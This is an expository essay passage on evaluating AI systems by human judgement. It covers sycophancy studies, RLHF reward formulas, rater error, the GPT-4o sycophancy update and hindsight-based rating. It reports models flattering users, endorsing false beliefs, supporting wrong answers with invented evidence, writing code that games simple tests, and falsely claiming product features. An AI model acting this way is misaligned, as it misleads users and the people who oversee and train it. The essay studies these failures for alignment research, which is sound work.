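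METR found reasons to doubt even the lower figures. It had worded two of the value questions so that the answers should roughly match, but they did not. It also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be over-represented.

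The respondents thought that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was recording slower work with AI. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Most respondents gave answers that were fairly consistent with their other answers, but they could still be wrong, so the survey is much better evidence of what technical workers believe than of what AI has done for them.

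### The feeling of having learnt

Learners have a similar difficulty, because a student who has had one lesson cannot compare it with the lesson she might have had instead. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues studied this with 149 Harvard physics students in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), before AI tutors were common.

The researchers split the students at random into two groups. In one room, an instructor lectured fluently and solved a set of problems while students filled in the answers. In the other, students first tried the problems in small groups, and their instructor then gave the same solutions. Both groups had the same slides and handouts. At the next class, on a different topic, the groups swapped methods. After each class the students rated how much they felt they had learnt and then took a 12-question test, written by someone who had not seen the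 teaching materials.

Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than students in the lectures, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the active classes did better on the test than about two-thirds of the lecture group, but about 70% of the lecture group had a stronger feeling of having learnt than that student did.

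The researchers think that students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for learning. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed and 14 described frustration or confusion. Trying a problem before you know how to solve it is unpleasant, and it exposes gaps that a clear explanation can hide. Students who already knew more physics were somewhat better at judging what they had learnt. This suggests that beginners in general will struggle to tell whether a lesson worked, because they need some of the knowledge it was meant to give them.

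Students may be able to learn to discount the feeling. Early in another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining these results and why fluent teaching can mislead. By the end of the semester, over 65% of the students said their opinion of active learning had improved. Some might have changed their minds without the talk, because students can discover the value of active learning as a course goes on.

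Students took the tests straight after class, so the tests measured what they could do that day rather than what they remembered at the end of the year. The results still show that the students' feeling of learning was a poor guide to how much they had just learnt.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues found a related problem with AI tutors in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). According to PsyPost, a science news site, they worked with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Over four 90-minute sessions, pupils practised mathematics either without AI or with one of two tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4. "GPT Base" worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while "GPT Tutor" had instructions designed to protect learning. Pupils then took a test without AI.

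During practice, pupils with GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than those without AI, and those with GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. But on the test, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI. The researchers concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a crutch. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its users did not do better on the test than pupils without AI.

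Pupils who had used ChatGPT did not realise that it had made them learn less, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. Those with the specially designed tutor believed they had done significantly better on the test when they had not. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work.

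The pupils had some reason for their optimism, because they had solved more problems during practice. A teacher who looked only at the practice grades would have reached the same wrong conclusion. A later test without AI exposed the mistake, but somebody had to decide that performance without AI mattered. If the pupils will always have AI available, such a test may seem irrelevant. Bastani and colleagues reply that AI makes errors, and that people need skills of their own to catch them.

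### Advice that people like

There is seldom a test of whether personal advice worked, so researchers must first decide what would count as a good result. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They looked at whether people were willing to repair a quarrel.

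They began by measuring how often AI models do this. On one Reddit forum, people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own past with an AI system that did one or the other. On seven-point scales, people whose system took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise put things right. The effects were larger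 in the imagined disputes.

Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality than the critical ones. In the live conversations, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return. Many described the flattering system as objective or fair. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those who believed it came from AI trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. Companies that train assistants on users' approval therefore risk rewarding flattery.

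The design leaves some doubt about how much of the difference flattery caused. The researchers compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral version, because participants often read neutral replies as taking their side. Criticism may have made some people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. The participants also reported what they intended to do, and some may never have done it.

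*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and others, 2026) describes a test in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic system or a neutral one. The neutral system offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second step removed any leftover praise. After a single conversation, people who used the sycophantic system did not blame the other person in the conflict more, or consider that person's point of view less, than people who used the neutral one. This gives some support to the idea that criticism accounts for part of Cheng and colleagues' result, but it does not refute that result, which concerned willingness to make amends.

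Ibrahim and colleagues also ran five other studies, with 3,075 people in all. They preregistered each one, which means that they put their plans on record before collecting the data. The first three showed what people look for in advice and what they get:

- 228 people said what support they would want with a personal problem. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from people close to them than from AI, but wanted practical information equally from both.
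- 391 people discussed a problem with one of the systems. They rated the sycophantic one higher than the neutral one for understanding and reassurance, and about the same for information.
- 592 people had a similar conversation and then thought about raising the problem with a friend, relative or partner. After the sycophantic system, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand.

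In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI system, or to no AI. Those with AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical agreement could do real harm, so the results may not hold for more ordinary requests.

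People who used the sycophantic system felt better after their conversations, and found the conversations more helpful, than people who used the neutral one. They also felt more understood by the system, increasingly so as the weeks passed. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. But they were a little less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group). The two groups did not differ in their general mood or in how much time they spent with others.

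The 0.19-point difference is small, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main prediction. They think people began to compare their friends with a system that always seemed to understand them. The data fit this explanation, since people in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Three weeks is too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade.

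In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three systems without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with about 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Many of them therefore seem to have known what they were choosing, rather than mistaking flattery for good advice.

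People also act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a randomised trial. Most had a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. The control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions. More than 60% said they had followed the advice even when it would be hard to reverse or have serious consequences.

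*Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised language models, cites an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted badly justified advice, which suggests they did not follow the system blindly. But a person who can spot a weak argument may still be unable to tell whether the advice will leave her better off.

In the UK trial, discussing a personal problem with a chatbot rather than hobbies made little difference to people's well-being. Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being with a single score that combined ten questionnaires on matters such as mood, anxiety and depression. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than the hobbies group. At the follow-up, the researchers detected no difference. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, we cannot tell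 from the trial whether either conversation was better than none. The trial also covered a single conversation, with a filter that removed harmful advice, so the results might be different for people who confide in a chatbot every night.

### Feelings and their causes

Sixteen of the 17 physics students whom Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Their test results could show that they learnt less from it, but not that they enjoyed it less. A student might misremember her enjoyment or exaggerate it to please the interviewer. But if she sincerely says during the lesson that she is enjoying it, it is hard to see what evidence could prove her wrong. The same is true of a patient who says that an injection hurts.

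A person is the authority on how she feels, but not on why. A participant in the three-week study could say that her satisfaction with her friends was 5.5 out of 7, and nobody could correct her. But she couldn't tell that it might have been 5.7 if she had been talking to the neutral system, because she didn't spend those weeks using it.

Many surveys ask about a feeling and its cause in one question. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Those who had followed the advice gave answers about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had not. But people who had chatted about hobbies showed the same difference, so it is not good evidence for the advice. Acting on almost any suggestion may lift people's spirits, or people who were already ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel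 better afterwards. Participants who answered "yes" could be trusted to know that they felt better, but much less to know why.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking people only how they feel and using random assignment to find the cause. Both the UK trial and the three-week study measured effects on well-being and satisfaction from people's own reports. The researchers corrected individual impressions by comparing them with other people's reports, and never had to claim to know people's feelings better than they did themselves. Anyone who thinks that feelings determine how well a life goes could accept both results.

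The same separation affects what we can conclude about the developers from the METR trial. If a developer prefers working with AI because she thinks it is faster, the trial undermines her reason. But if she prefers it because the work is less tiring, she may rather work 119 easy minutes than 100 hard ones, and the trial gives her no reason to change her mind. Her employer, who pays for her time, might prefer the 100 minutes. METR measured time because it wanted to know about productivity, and its result doesn't show whether time mattered most to the developers.

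Cheng and colleagues' choice of outcome is also open to question. Being willing to apologise is good when one is at fault, and in the imagined disputes the forum's readers had judged that the participant was at fault. In the live conversations, however, the researchers had only one side of each story. Some participants may have been right to stand their ground, and a system that encouraged them to apologise would have given them worse advice than one that didn't. Similarly, a woman who becomes less satisfied with her friends after three weeks of talking to a flattering chatbot may be judging them by an unfair standard, or she may have noticed that they never listen.

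The well-being score in the UK trial could miss benefits that take longer to appear. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to have a lump examined may be more anxious three weeks later, while she waits for the results, and her score would fall even if the appointment saved her life.

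## What happens when a system is trained to win approval?

If someone overrates a flattering chatbot and a developer trains it on that rating, the chatbot becomes slightly more likely to flatter the next person. The same rating in a survey would leave the chatbot unchanged. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies above critical ones, so training on their ratings would have encouraged flattery. How much harm such ratings do depends on how developers turn them into a reward, and on what else they reward.

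### From choices to a reward

Developers begin with a base model, which they have trained only to predict text. They usually train it next on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, which comes next, the preference model gives each answer a number, its reward. Most developers connect these rewards to raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians. If answers A and B have rewards rA and rB, the chance that a rater prefers A is

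1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is two points ahead wins 88% of the time. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every reward would change nothing. Developers adjust the preference model until its predicted chances fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

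Suppose a man asks a chatbot to check his plan for a café. He believes it will make a profit within three months, but he has forgotten to include the rent. One answer points this out. The other praises the plan and adds some useful advice about suppliers. Raters give each answer a score equal to its quality plus 0.8 times its agreement with the user, where agreement is 1 if the answer endorses his belief and 0 if it doesn't. The accurate answer has a quality of 2.0 and an agreement of 0, so it scores 2.0. The flattering answer has a quality of 1.5 and an agreement of 1, so it scores higher, at 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3.

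The gap of 0.3 means the flattering answer wins about 57% of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57. If raters had cared only about quality, it would have won about 38% of the time. A developer who looked through the choices would see raters almost evenly split.

Developers then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards. A system that only maximises reward will flatter the café owner every time, because flattery earns 2.3 rather than 2.0. In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which softens the effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what ideal training of this kind would produce. Their result implies that training multiplies the odds of flattery in the café example by exp(β × 0.3), where β measures how hard the developers push for reward. If the model initially flatters one time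 in five, the odds start at 1 to 4.

| Pressure for reward (β) | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 99% |

The raters' choices are the same in every row. Training has turned their slight bias into a nearly uniform policy.

An evaluator who treats judgement as evidence will object that the accurate answer was better and the system has almost stopped giving it. Someone who treats judgement as the criterion also has grounds to object, because 43% of the choices went to the accurate answer. The preference model would assign the same rewards whether every rater wavered between the two answers or 57% of raters always preferred praise and 43% always preferred the accurate answer. In the second case, the trained system would almost always give a large minority the answer they liked less.

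Real preference models do not always favour agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available preference models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then tried best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

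Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training produces more sycophancy when the person who asks the question also rates the answers. They have not tested this, but if they are right, the problem would apply to the thumbs-up button, which would let the café owner rate the answer to his own question.

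### Early findings

Researchers observed sycophancy well before they had this account of it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user said they had written it or liked it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

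To test whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train preference models. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, which is close to the tilt in the café example. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

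Since raters rewarded both truth and agreement, it was hard to predict what training on their choices would do. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The same preference model yielded more truthful answers when they added a request for truthfulness to the conversations it scored. It could evidently distinguish truth from flattery to some extent, but in ordinary use it did not always score truthful answers higher.

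All five assistants are now old. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the origin of the behaviour in 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did. This places the origin after the base model, but it does not prove that raters' preferences are responsible, because later training also includes supervised fine-tuning.

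There is also some doubt about what such tests measure. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for calling answers sycophantic without finding out how people perceive them. A user who challenges an answer and receives an apology and a new answer may see flattery, good manners or a willingness to reconsider. But if the first answer was correct and the second is wrong, the user is worse informed, however she interprets the tone.

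### When raters cannot check the answer

In the café example, a rater who knows about the rent can at least recognise flattery. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied two tasks in which raters had trouble telling whether an answer was right. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers applied RLHF to small open models and had people judge the models' answers from before and after this training, on 250 questions per task. Judges had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

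| Task | Change in approval after RLHF | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a general preference model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, with a preference model made for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second case, people were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people's approval of its answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

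After training, the reading models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programming model produced code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. The researchers had noticed that people typically tried a program on two or three simple tests, so instead of using a preference model for this task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Its programs often passed the judges' tests but failed on harder cases.

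If raters always made the same errors, a developer could measure how often they were wrong and discount their verdicts accordingly. Wen and colleagues' results show why this may fail. Training on approval made approval less reliable, so an error rate measured before training would have been too low afterwards. However, the models were small even for 2024, and the raters were in a hurry. Experts with no time limit would have caught more of the mistakes.

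### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI saw this happen outside the laboratory in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

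The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, so we should be careful about blaming the user ratings alone.

Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test designed to detect sycophancy before a launch. It chose to follow the users' response despite the testers' unease, and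 later described this as "the wrong call".

That choice was between two kinds of human judgement. Many of the A/B test's numbers were counts of what users liked, and the testers' more accurate warning was an impression that nobody had quantified. The testers had some advantages over the users, because they had spent a long time with the model and knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. They were judging the model against a standard, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up may only mean that she enjoyed the reply.

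OpenAI's first statement, reproduced on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the problem arose because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment that pleases a user at first may irritate her after twenty more. User feedback did help to expose the fault, as it was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend after the release. The company has since committed to blocking launches over problems with behaviour or personality, even when A/B test results look good.

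### Warmth and accuracy

Training for approval could also make a system less accurate indirectly, if raters like a friendly manner and training for friendliness increases errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training for friendliness has this effect. They took about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make each one warmer without changing its content or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

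The warm versions' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In the researchers' illustration, a user who feels down about everything says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right.

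Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model whose knowledge score fell, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

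No rater rewarded agreement in this experiment, so it shows that a friendly style can reduce accuracy without any training on approval. It does not show how much of the sycophancy in commercial chatbots arises this way. Ibrahim and colleagues think developers might be able to avoid the trade-off, for example by training on replies from skilled therapists who disagree with people warmly but honestly.

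### What users approve of in real conversations

Experiments like these do not show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users, which they defined as leading people to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. Claude models classified the conversations so the researchers did not have to read users' messages. On a sample that people had also rated, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale.

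The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a user valued or did next, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for instance, Claude confirmed a user's delusion that the government was plotting against him. It had potential to distort actions if the user let Claude make personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner, and seemed to send Claude's wording unchanged.

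Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

To see whether users minded, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average. This was true of all three kinds. The pattern also held across different subjects, so the mix of topics does not explain it.

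Ratings followed a different pattern when transcripts contained signs that disempowerment had actually happened. They were well below average if users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. Some of these users had sent a message drafted by Claude to a former partner or a relative, then told Claude that "it wasn't me". But ratings were above average if users had adopted false beliefs. Most of these users kept believing them, even after some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators.

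The ratings are low partly because of how the researchers identified these cases. They often recognised a regrettable action by the user's own expression of regret, and someone who has just complained about a conversation is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Even so, the ratings reflected harm only if users had noticed it before they rated. A person who wrongly comes to believe, with a chatbot's help, that her colleagues are spying on her will probably be grateful to the chatbot.

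The result for potential disempowerment is harder to interpret. A man who asks for a script for a difficult phone call may know what he wants and just be bad at phone calls. He could then be right to give the reply a thumbs-up. The researchers also accept that their finding might reflect a lasting human desire to defer. They did not know how the same users would have rated a different reply. Users chose which conversations to rate, and each rating covered a whole conversation rather than the part that caused concern. Potentially disempowering conversations were popular, but the data don't show whether people liked them because they were disempowering.

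Sharma and colleagues next tested whether a preference model would pass this approval on to a trained system. They wrote 360 artificial requests designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used best-of-N sampling to select the highest-scoring ones. Selecting with their standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not change the rate of disempowering answers much on these requests. The café example would suggest an increase. The average could conceal increases on some requests and decreases on others, as in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. The model that graded the answers also sometimes classified near-identical responses differently.

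### Adding other rewards

Developers now train on much more than approval, though human feedback is still central. OpenAI says it rewards answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the Model Spec, and that users like. The company has to decide how much weight to give each of these signals, and the GPT-4o update suggests that changing the weights can matter as much as the choice of signals.

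Developers can also add written principles for how the model should behave, then use AI to generate training examples that follow them or to grade answers against them. A principle against endorsing false beliefs could work as a deduction from the reward. In the café example, deducting 0.8 from the flattering answer's score would cancel the raters' bias and lower the score to 1.5, below the accurate answer's 2.0. Shapira and colleagues propose a smaller deduction, just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse. In this example, a deduction of 0.3 would leave both answers at 2.0, and the model would keep flattering one time in five, as it did before training.

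Either deduction requires a way to detect when an answer endorses a false belief. If the developers penalised all agreement, the model would lose reward for telling a careful café owner that his sums were right. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a mistake by omission. A detector will make errors, and training hard against it may produce answers that exploit them.

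An expert grader, such as an accountant, would notice the missing rent, but Wen and colleagues consider careful, untimed expert judgement too expensive for large-scale training. Developers can use it for smaller sets of examples or for checks before a release, as OpenAI did with its testers.

Other tasks have answers that a computer can check, such as a mathematical problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. The reward then does not depend on whether anyone likes the answer, so flattery does not increase it. Predicting the café's break-even date could become a task of this kind if the developers supplied the true costs, but a computer could not check whether the man would be happy running a café.

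Even with all these additions, a developer may not know whether an answer helped the person who asked for it. A letter of condolence can be truthful, follow every written principle and impress an expert grader, yet the woman who has to sign it may notice at once that it sounds nothing like her. OpenAI reports that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real use helps it find subtle changes of tone or style that its tests miss.

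Complaints may be better evidence than praise, because someone who complains has usually noticed something, while someone who is pleased may have overlooked a mistake, as the users who adopted false beliefs apparently did. But the café owner might give a thumbs-down to the answer that mentions his rent. If the developers treat every thumbs-down as a sign of a fault in the answer, they will again train the model to leave the rent out.

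## Does later or better-informed judgement repair the test?

The café owner who gives a thumbs-down to an answer about his rent might change his mind when the first bill arrives. A developer could keep the owner's judgement as the test but ask for it later, once he has seen the results of the advice. This would be the judgement of an actual person who knows more than he did but not everything, unlike the idealised judgement that philosophers appeal to. Waiting should help if people misjudge a system because they cannot foresee its results, but it may not help if they misremember what happened or if using the system has changed what they care about.

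### Rating after the results are in

Real consequences can take years to appear, and some of them are harmful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating them instead. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In ordinary RLHF, someone who rates shopping advice has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the advice itself influences her guess. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making her too optimistic. RLHS changes what the rater knows:

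1. A user asks the chatbot about some products and reads its replies.
2. The user buys one of them, or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
4. The rater sees the outcome, and only then picks the better of two such conversations.

Developers then train the chatbot on these choices in the usual way. The world model's input leaves out what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even if the world model makes mistakes. That seems right for exaggeration, but a chatbot could still learn to steer people towards a brand whose outcomes the world model overestimates.

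In the main test, the chatbot had access to the price and eight features of each of three products, and the user had to ask about them. Each user had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,000 scored 0.67.

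Language models played the users and raters during training. A small Llama 2 model trained on their immediate ratings learnt to please them while its advice got worse. Average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase scored −0.71. When the ratings were made with hindsight, average satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the purchase score rose to 0.18. In one case, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

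The researchers then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. The participants rated it twice, before and after buyers learnt whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, which gave the researchers a measure of regret.

| Average result | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
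| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The early ratings showed almost no difference between the chatbots. The later ratings showed a large one, and they agreed with the purchase scores. This is good evidence that hindsight can correct a rating when the rater lacked a fact that someone can supply later.

However, the task suited the method. The researchers told participants what to want, so each purchase was either suitable or not, and nobody had to use the television they chose. People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If the chatbot had wrongly told one of them that no television was suitable, she would not have learned of the mistake.

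Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater who sees far enough ahead will judge almost as if she had seen the whole future. The proof relies on discounting, or counting later results for less. Suppose results arrive monthly, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and each month counts nine-tenths as much as the month before. The whole future is then worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. After a year, up to 2.8 of those points are still to come, and after four years only about 0.06. Someone who thinks a pupil's life at thirty matters as much as her life at thirteen would reject the discount and have to wait much longer. The proof also assumes that the user's preferences stay the same.

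### Second thoughts in everyday use

Outside a simulation, researchers have to identify when people know more and ask for their judgement then. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If a related email later appeared in a person's Gmail account, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about travel, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked for new ratings.

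Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. They revised their rating of the answer's relevance 54 times, 36 of them downwards, and their trust in the answer 40 times, 32 of them downwards. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learnt that her employer had repealed the policy. Another raised his ratings for accuracy and relevance after reading several papers on the subject.

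Of the five qualities, only trust showed a statistically significant change in its average rating, and only just (p = 0.045). If none of the averages had really changed and the five tests were independent, at least one would still fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The study is better evidence that people revise their ratings than that they revise them in a particular direction.

The study also cannot show that the second ratings were more accurate, because the researchers did not measure how well the advice had worked. They acknowledge that some changes may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to think a result was more predictable than it was. Taking part may have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated questions had made her notice how often the AI agreed with her. An email was only a rough sign that someone had acted on the advice. Also, 69% of the conversations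 the extension captured were about homework.

### When memory misjudges

A later judgement can be worse than an earlier one. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The students recorded their discomfort throughout. Asked afterwards which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

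The long trial contained all the pain of the short trial and more, so nobody trying to minimise pain would choose it. Most of the students knew it had lasted longer, but they remembered it as less uncomfortable overall, and their choices followed that memory.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this with a pattern they had seen in other studies, in which people judge a past experience mainly by its worst moment and its end. After 60 seconds, average discomfort was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, where it then fell to 5.69 by the end. If we treat the 60-second reading as the worst moment and average it with the final reading, the short trial scores 8.44 and the long one about 7.0. The explanation also fits the differences between students. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end of the long trial, 17 chose that trial, while the other 11 students split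 almost evenly.

The researchers call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had just spent 60 seconds in the water would choose another 30 over a dry towel. Nothing in the students' comments suggested that they had chosen extra pain for the sake of a better memory, although that could be a reason to choose it, since they would keep the memory long after the pain had gone.

If a developer replaces immediate ratings with a survey at the end of the month, a tutoring system trained on that survey could learn to finish each frustrating lesson with a few easy questions. Pupils might then remember the lessons more fondly, even though the frustrating part lasted just as long.

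In the cold-water experiment, the evidence that the students later chose wrongly still came from their own reports at the time. The best time to ask someone therefore depends on the question. People know more about a pain while they feel it, even though a shopper knows more about her television after it arrives.

### When the system changes the judge

Sometimes a person's later judgement differs from her earlier one because she wants different things, even though she has forgotten nothing and learnt no new fact. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an AI system should aim for if its own actions can cause such a change.

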